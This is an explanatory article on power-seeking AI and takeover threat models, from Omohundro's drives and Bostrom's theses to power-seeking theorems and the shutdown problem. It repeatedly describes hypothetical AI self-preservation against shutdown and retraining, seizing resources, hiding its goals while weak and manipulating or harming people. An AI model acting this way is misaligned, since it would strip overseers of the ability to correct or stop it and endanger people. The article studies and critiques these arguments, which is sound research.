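# Humans as resources and obstacles in the goals of a power-seeking AI

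## What does it mean for an AI to treat people as resources or as obstacles?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued about what would happen to people if a very capable AI pursued a goal that had nothing to do with them. People could be useful to such an AI because they work, trade, repair machines and run power stations. They could also be in its way, because they can switch it off, and because they occupy land and use energy that would serve its goal. The best-known statement of this worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in a 2008 book chapter that an AI would neither hate nor love the reader, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

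An AI that treats people as resources or obstacles is indifferent to them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) locates the danger in the fact that people need scarce resources to live and an AI may have other uses for those resources, rather than in the science-fiction idea of machines that resent their low status. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this indifference to the way builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site. The AI doesn't need to have feelings. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, and most talk of what an AI "wants" is shorthand for that.

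Atoms are a small part of what people can offer or withhold, though. In the 2008 chapter, the line follows a scenario in which the AI already has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Such an AI no longer needs anyone's labour and has little to fear from anyone's resistance. Without that assumption, what people know, own, build and can shut down matters a good deal. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky restated the point in economic terms, saying that for an AI that makes paperclips, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, namely the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. The AI would have to weigh that cost, which may be large or small, against what the person contributes and how hard they would be to remove.

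### Goals, power and loss of control

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point (*Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

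Many of these shared goals amount to gaining power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes (mathematical treatments define it more narrowly). The concern is mainly about power held by a misaligned AI, one whose goals or behaviour differ seriously from what its developers intended. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with ordinary industrial accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would also actively resist the people trying to contain it, possibly with more intelligence than they have.

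Discussions of what might follow often conflate takeover, disempowerment and extinction. Takeover means misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, against people's will. Disempowerment means people lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Extinction means nobody survives. A takeover entails disempowerment, but the AI systems in charge might leave people alive, and people might also lose control gradually without any AI seizing it. Carlsmith gives the steps separate premises. In one, misaligned systems seek power and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth. In the next, this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. Only the last premise makes that disempowerment an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts this argument,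 also separates disempowerment from catastrophe. One can therefore consistently expect some AI systems to seek power and doubt that they would have much success.

### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's theses

The modern form of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Among other things, these systems would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification, and acquire resources.

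In a short talk from March 2008, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so letting someone unplug it would be very bad for its goal. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play chess, as they would help with almost any goal, and a goal that covers only chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro rejected the assumption that a machine with a harmless goal will be harmless, but he thought careful design could prevent this behavior.

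The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He objected to the word "drive", since nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though filing one serves many goals. He also split the argument into two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a system could have a great deal of that skill while caring only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

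The thesis is about which goals an AI could have, not which goals a real AI is likely to have. Bostrom separately judged that a sand-counting AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but he did so before developers began training large language models on human writing.

The prediction that an AI would treat people as resources or obstacles rests on the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's version, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He described five such goals and acknowledged where the case for each is weaker.

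| Convergent goal | Why it helps | Where Bostrom sees it weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may have little use for any particular copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals unchanged) | A later version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones | An agent may change its goals so that others can trust its promises |
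| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | An agent with reliable expert advice may need less intelligence of its own |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more out of the same inputs | Developing and adopting it may cost more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy serve almost any project | Without cheap ways to gather and use them, more may not be worth the cost |

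Several of the exceptions concern other agents, which for an early AI would include people. Expert advisers are a resource, and so are partners who will keep a bargain, provided they can trust the AI to keep its side. Bostrom comments on the position of people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The "might" matters because people are always made of matter, but whether they are a threat depends on what they can do to a particular AI.

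### How people can matter to a goal that is not about them

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a factory and tells it to maximise output. Bostrom described a more extreme case in Vice's *Simulated universe thinker Nick Bostrom hasn't stopped believing*, in which a superintelligent AI, perhaps one built to run a paperclip factory, has reasons to harm people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. In an ordinary factory, people are connected to the AI's goal in several other ways.

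The matter and energy in human bodies would add almost nothing to the AI's output. The resources people consume matter more. MIRI points to the air, sunlight, water and food that people depend on, all of which an AI could divert to other purposes. A town beside the AI's factory, for example, uses electricity that could run another production line.

For a good while, however, people would matter most as workers and trading partners, because an AI has no body of its own. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence without direct means of affecting the physical world might manipulate people into doing what it wants, or into giving it the means to build its own infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that hires people who don't know about one another for small, innocent-looking tasks until it controls its own supply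 chains. Both scenarios assume that the AI would need people only temporarily, which is disputable. A common argument holds that an AI would not trade with people, just as people do not trade with ants, because the strong can take what they want from the weak. Katja Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is broadly wrong even for ants.

People can also stop an AI, retrain it or change its task. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. In If Anyone Builds It's *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, the robot keeps out of the path of a truck for the same reason. Neither example requires a survival instinct. Dodging a truck harms nobody, but disabling an off switch puts the robot in conflict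 with anyone who wants to turn it off. MIRI argues that an AI similarly has reason to avoid being retrained to pursue a different goal, because the change would count as a loss by the standard of its current goal.

People who have built one powerful AI can build another. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is especially urgent for a misaligned superintelligence, because a rival could destroy it or force it to share resources, and it does not control when the rival arrives. They think this deadline might even push a young AI to act too soon. In the factory example, the equivalent is a manager looking for a replacement system.

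People own many of the resources an AI might want, such as the field next to a factory, the mine that supplies its ore and the power station down the road. Owners can refuse to sell, go to court or hire guards, but they can also name a price. A contested resource therefore gives an AI a reason to deal with people as well as a reason to push them aside, and which of the two is easier will vary from case to case.

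An AI may also harm people who are neither useful to it nor in its way. In MIRI's version, self-replicating machinery spreads so fast that its waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. That scenario requires an AI that thinks at superhuman speed and can build such machinery. An AI would need neither ability to run a factory that poisons a river because its target counts only finished goods, as human managers have often done.

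MIRI compares people who block an AI's goal to a wall. The comparison describes the motive well, because an AI could act against these people without hating them. But it leaves out that people, unlike walls, can notice that an AI is planning to act against them, and may resist or accept an offer to stop blocking its goal.

### The same person on different days

On Monday a motor burns out, and the factory's electrician replaces it. No software could have done that, so for a few hours the factory's output depends on her. On Tuesday the warehouse is full, so the managers decide to halve production and send her to shut down one of the two lines. Her skills and the AI's goal haven't changed, but she is now about to cut output, which makes her an obstacle to that goal.

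She is also still useful to the AI. If it locks her out of the switch room, it may have nobody to replace the next motor that fails. Suppose a year later the company installs robots that can do all her repairs. She becomes much less valuable as a worker, but she can still pull the switch. If the robots turn out to fail every few weeks, she becomes valuable again.

Bostrom illustrated the general pattern with an AI that calculates decimals of pi. People might be able to arrange things so that the AI would get the most decimals by promoting human welfare. If destroying the human species would later yield more, its behaviour would change at once. He concluded that people's usefulness to an AI is a poor guarantee of their safety, which seems right for an agent with that goal and that much power. The electrician's case shows that a change in circumstances can also make people more useful, and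 that much of what counts as being "in the way" is something no agent would think worth fighting over.

How the AI treats the electrician depends partly on its goal. Tuesday's order is a setback if the goal is output without limit, as is every later order like it, but not if the goal is to maximise output only for as long as the managers ask for it. Her treatment also depends on what the AI can do physically. While its machines need human repair, harming the people who repair them reduces output. That stops being true only with what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every person died. The AI could also find the managers a new customer, wait for the warehouse to empty, or argue for a smaller cut. Stopping the electrician by force makes sense only if it serves the AI's goal better than any of these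 alternatives.

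## Would almost any goal give an AI a reason to seek power?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued their case in words, and others have since tried to prove it mathematically. A small example shows most of the idea. Suppose an AI can go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it reaches a corridor with three rooms and must choose one to stay in. The four possible end states are therefore shutdown and the three rooms.

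Nobody knows what this AI wants, so we can model the value it places on each end state as an independent random draw from the same distribution. Each end state then has a one in four chance of being the AI's favourite. Three of the four are rooms to the right, so an AI that heads for its favourite goes right three times in four. With 999 rooms instead of three, it would go right 999 times in 1,000. The AI prefers shutdown to any particular room half the time, so it usually goes right only because there are more rooms.

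### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this sort of counting into theorems about Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does). Each process has a finite set of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

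Power, in this setting, is the agent's ability to collect reward from a given state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the corridor example are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

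These numbers depend on the distribution, though. If the AI is certain to want shutdown and nothing else, shutdown is the most powerful state it can be in. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by using symmetry. An AI that gives shutdown a value of 10 and the three rooms values of 6, 3 and 1 goes left. The same four numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 different orders. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18, so the AI goes right in 18 of the 24 cases. Any other four distinct numbers would give the same result. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that for every reward function, at least as many of its reshufflings favour the action as favour the alternative.

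The method works when the options on one side of a choice include a copy of the options on the other. In models of this kind, shutdown is usually a dead end, while an agent that keeps running can reach many other end states. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies which maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, if a ghost on the left is about to kill the player, most reward functions favour going right, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score.

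The result has several limits. "Most" refers to a count of reshufflings, and Turner and colleagues note that some of these may be more likely than others in practice. The result also depends on the AI's patience. An AI with γ = 0 cares only about its next step, so it compares shutdown with the corridor itself and chooses each half the time. And the action that brings more power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one step leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the step towards more power is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

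### Stripping a region for resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, directly model how an agent acquires resources. The agent divides a pool of resources among the separate regions of a universe, and what it can do in each region depends on the resources it uses there. Its utility, a number for how well things have gone by its own standard, is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. People live in one region, and the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

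A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region, such as building solar panels, that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. The paper proves that if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region where people live. An agent that cares a little about that region does the same, provided its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

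"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy "Bit Universe" to illustrate an agent's incentive to take resources. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, permanently destroying it, to get one unit of energy, which it can use to turn a 0 into a 1. As long as enough 0s remain elsewhere, the agent burns every digit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. It also changes the regions it cares about, turning digits into 1s and burning nearly all the rest.

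Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful and indifferent agent would find it worthwhile to strip the Earth of its resources. A square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, roughly a hundred million joules of chemical energy in plants and other biomass. Space holds far more energy, but they argue that the agent would still have reason to take the Earth's because it could take both.

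In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds this plausible but unsurprising. He compares an agent that cared nothing for people to himself, who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that designers choose the weights, so they could give the human region a high one. That wouldn't help much in the Bit Universe, because an agent that gives a region a high weight fills it with 1s regardless of what its inhabitants want. People would need an agent that cares about what they want, and the theorems don't show how hard such an agent is to build. The model can also barely represent people resisting the agent, since they appear in it only as the contents of a region.

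### Random desires, and what they favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be effectively random and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random value to every possible world, much like the rooms off the corridor. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This settles little, because shutdown is also equally likely to be better or worse than any one room. Sia's choice depends on which act it prefers to all the others, and Gallow finds three biases in that comparison.

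Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result may be very good or very bad for Sia, while the value of an act with many possible results tends to average out, so such an act is less often the best option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of Sia choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because a later Sia with the same desires will choose what the present Sia would want. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The remaining bias is towards choices that leave more choices for later. If, on each of many days, Sia can take that day's prize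 or wait for the next, most of its possible plans begin with waiting.

Gallow accepts the arithmetic, since waiting for prizes is the corridor example again, but he disputes that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, after which the game ends, or play a round of Russian roulette with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger. The case is artificial, since staying alive doesn't normally end the game, but it shows that the bias is towards having options and favours survival only where survival brings more of them. Having more options can also make the future less predictable. In an online reply to a commenter, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of these two biases would be stronger.

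He finds no general bias towards better technology, more resources or greater intelligence. Greater intelligence may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

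This result depends heavily on Gallow's assumption that the value of one world carries no information about the value of another. But an AI would probably value similar outcomes similarly. If the three rooms differ only in their wallpaper, almost any AI will find them equally good. The AI is then in effect choosing between shutdown and one room, and it goes right only half the time.

### From useful to pursued

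Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this weakness to pose a dilemma. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can move around in but never leave, and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has thirty rooms and the corridor has three, an AI with random values would prefer Dreamland ten times in eleven. If AI systems would really behave that way, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If the systems would instead notice that the rooms in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states can't show that they would avoid shutdown either.

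This objection to counting states seems sound. It doesn't undermine the simpler argument about the coffee-fetching robot, which can't do its job from Dreamland or when it is switched off. But that argument assumes something about the AI's goal, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such assumptions.

Thorstad objects more broadly that Bostrom's thesis conflates claims of very different strength. Power may help agents achieve many different goals, but it is a further claim that many agents are likely to pursue it, and a much stronger one that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try to become one,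 given the time it would take. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might likewise prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize resources. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic objection that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts are inadequate.

As Thorstad reads it, the shutdown result would explain why an AI already intent on disempowering people would be hard to stop, but not why it set out to disempower them.

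Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled values reveal much about a real agent. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Counting reshuffled goals predicts behaviour only if training could easily have produced those goals. Thorstad thinks this unlikely for capable systems that learn from large amounts of human writing. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood the limits of the instruction, but weaker evidence of what a system would do when carrying out a task rather than answering a question about one.

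### When nobody can rank the options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries open to it, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some sacrifice or risk to get there. Tarsney assumes very little about the agent's goals, only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that any pattern of values is possible and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

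Real choices are rarely so simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one agents with random goals will tend to choose. With four end states, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any single end state, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single end state to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

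| The agent's values for the four end states | Ruling one out | Favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which position is more powerful depends on the preferences of the agent choosing between them. An agent that is content with almost any outcome wants the power to prevent the one it objects to, while an agent that dislikes almost every outcome wants the power to pursue its favourite.

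The difficulty mostly disappears for an AI that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such power includes every other kind, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position to it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about one that lives among many comparably strong agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life. He also answers Gallow's warning about likelihoods, at least for this case, by arguing that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". How much an AI would risk for such power still depends on its goal and on how well it could achieve that goal without the power.

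### Perfect agents and trained models

These models assume agents that choose perfectly, which no trained AI system does. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also show that assuming perfect choice can overstate an agent's power. For any given reader, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would conclude that readers have the power to win the lottery. Similarly, a state might lead to three end states, two of which the agent can reach only by one exact action each out of an astronomically large number. Under the formal definition, this state has more power than a neighbour with two end states that are easy to reach, but an agent that has to find the right actions by trial and error would do better at the neighbour. For such an agent, learning how its environment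 works is itself a way of gaining power.

A trained model also does not simply adopt its reward function as a goal. Thorstad distinguishes the reward function that developers use in training from whatever the model learns to pursue internally, if it learns to pursue anything. A model may use complicated internal processes to score well on a simple reward. So even if most reward functions in some environment favour seeking power, researchers would still have to find out what the models trained on them have learned.

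Developers don't choose rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good ones, although they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Developers' choices could make power-seeking more or less likely than random rewards would. Training on human writing, with penalties for misconduct, should make some kinds less likely. But companies want AI agents that finish long jobs in the outside world, where having money and staying switched on are useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that if a system roughly maximises utility and can work out how to strip a region of its resources, it would very likely do so.

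### Power, and power over people

An AI could want many options without wanting fewer for anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they have not proved this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Thorstad points out that an AI might seek the best position from which to benefit humanity or save the whales. Gallow observes that getting rid of people could even reduce an AI's options, because other agents keep presenting it with new decisions.

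Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. They can't all have this power if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, because then one person can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't block it.

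The same reasoning applies if a woman with a shutdown switch is standing in the corridor. If she is happy for the AI to enter any room, the switch does not restrict it, and it has no reason to take the switch from her. If she will shut it down for heading to the third room, an AI with random values has a reason to want the switch one time in four, since that is how often the third room is its favourite. If she would shut it down for heading to any of the three, it has a reason three times in four. It would still have to weigh that reason against the difficulty of taking the switch and what she might do if it tried and failed.

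## Why would people count as obstacles?

How much the woman in the corridor matters to an AI depends on how likely she is to use her switch and what the AI would lose if she did. Other people can build a competing AI, and they own land, power stations and computers that the first could use.

### What an override costs an AI

Override is people's ability to stop an AI, retrain it or change its task. Suppose a goal yields X if everyone leaves the AI alone, people intervene with probability v, and an intervention costs the goal L. The expected yield is then

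X − vL

Suppose the factory AI will make 1,000 pumps this year if the factory stays open, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the managers will close it in July, which would reduce output by 500 pumps. Expected output is 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 950, so the managers' power to close the factory lowers it by 50 pumps. Removing that power would raise expected output if doing so meant making 40 fewer pumps, but not if it meant making 60 fewer.

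The formula assumes that the goal needs the AI to keep running. An AI whose only task is to get a shipment out by noon loses nothing if someone switches it off at one o'clock. The formula also assumes that the AI gains nothing from being corrected. If a manager halts the line because a bearing is about to seize, the halt might lose 3 pumps and save 200. L is then −197, so the AI does better with the manager there.

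L also has to include everything the AI cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Such an AI would lose 500 pumps if the factory closed, but resisting the closure would set back its goal of respecting what people want.

Finally, v depends partly on what the AI does. Managers seldom close a factory that gives them what they want, so an AI can often lower v by doing its job well. Appearing to do it well might also work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, for instance, that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself has reason to hide its goals while it is weaker than people.

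### When an override is worth having

In the formula, the managers are much like lightning, which strikes with some probability and does some damage. But managers usually have a reason for closing a factory, and an AI might learn something from that reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a model around this difference. The paper traces the off switch idea to Alan Turing, who in a 1951 radio talk imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

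The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she knows whether the action is good for her, she allows it in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Her power to stop the robot meant 50 fewer pumps in the factory, but here it adds 4 to the expected value the robot is trying to maximize.

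Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never the worse choice if the person always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But her decision has to depend on the action's value. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. In the table, the action is still worth either +10 or −10.

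| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Go ahead | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking, and it loses something if the person ever answers wrongly. Sometimes we would want a robot not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain and mistaken would also see no reason to ask.

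Unequal stakes can make the robot much less tolerant of error. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all values being equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking and doing as she says is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better not to ask. People misspeak, change their minds and deceive themselves more often than that. If the chance were 2%, Rob would still not object to hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

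The game was meant to spare designers from having to write down exactly what people want. Neth's broader complaint is that if Rob defers only when its initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth also notes that the proof holds only if Rob maximises expected utility and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to find out what Alice thinks.

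An AI may also know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), but new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5).

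If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only if she has the new system, and the pair score 1 on average. They score 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Both are rational and want the same thing, yet the best plan sometimes has the assistant act without asking her. If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could make every decision herself and they would score 2. But Garber and colleagues also find cases in which opening a limited channel between the two, or giving the person more information, makes the AI defer less.

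Designers could make an AI less certain so that it defers more, but an AI that is unsure about everything is not much use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for developers of general-purpose assistants.

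All of these models assume that the AI is trying to serve the person, which may not be true of a misaligned AI. When the managers decide to close the factory, an AI that wants only pumps learns a lot about the managers but nothing about how to make more pumps, so their decision is again just a loss of 500. The off-switch game is best read as a proposal for building an AI that would value being overridden, and it gives no reason to think that an AI with some other goal would.

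### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether an AI could be useful without caring about its off switch. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These choices change only the probability of a press. He proves in his first theorem that an agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers a press.

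| Condition | What it requires | Thornley on dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | Some promise, but known designs still have faults |
| Backward induction | It predicts its own next choice and plans accordingly | An agent that can't think one step ahead would hardly be useful |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it interfered with the button | The natural candidate, but a trained aversion may fail |
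| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | Hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Hard to see how this would help |
| Better chances | It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | Seems necessary for sensible choices under uncertainty |

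The theorem would be harmless if useful agents had no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that they usually have one. For example, an agent that discovers facts might run for a short or long time and find between zero and five facts, preferring more facts to fewer for any given length of run. That makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

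This argument requires completeness as well as option set independence and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. An agent could also prefer a short run with five facts to a long run with four, which would give it a reason to get itself switched off. That is no better for the people using it.

The third theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to prevent shutdown. It keeps those three conditions and adds that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes. An agent with any patience will sometimes give up a little now for more later. Thornley's fact-finder would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and it considers a day of finding nothing no better than having shut down the day before. So it would give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown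 that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more, and patience is much of what makes an agent useful on long projects.

A developer might try to train an AI to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The AI might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh a large enough incentive to interfere. He prefers to give up the requirement that preferences be complete and train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent would ignore vL when making decisions.

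Training agents to be neutral about how long a game lasts also has a drawback. Thorstad discusses small agents that Cullen and colleagues trained this way to collect coins on a grid. In one example, an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent does so only about half the time. The neutral agent passes up the longer game about half the time, however many coins that game offers.

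Thorstad also argues that the first theorem leaves out the most important case, in which people have asked the AI to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things off the pavement but drops them when told to. An emphatic request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an AI that cares at all about people's wishes will care about defying one. He accepts that AI systems won't always do what we want, but thinks it is a much bigger claim that they would cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

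Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar apply the reshuffling argument to trained agents, assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, the agent may do better by staying on under most of those functions. Thorstad objects that models generalise, if imperfectly, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

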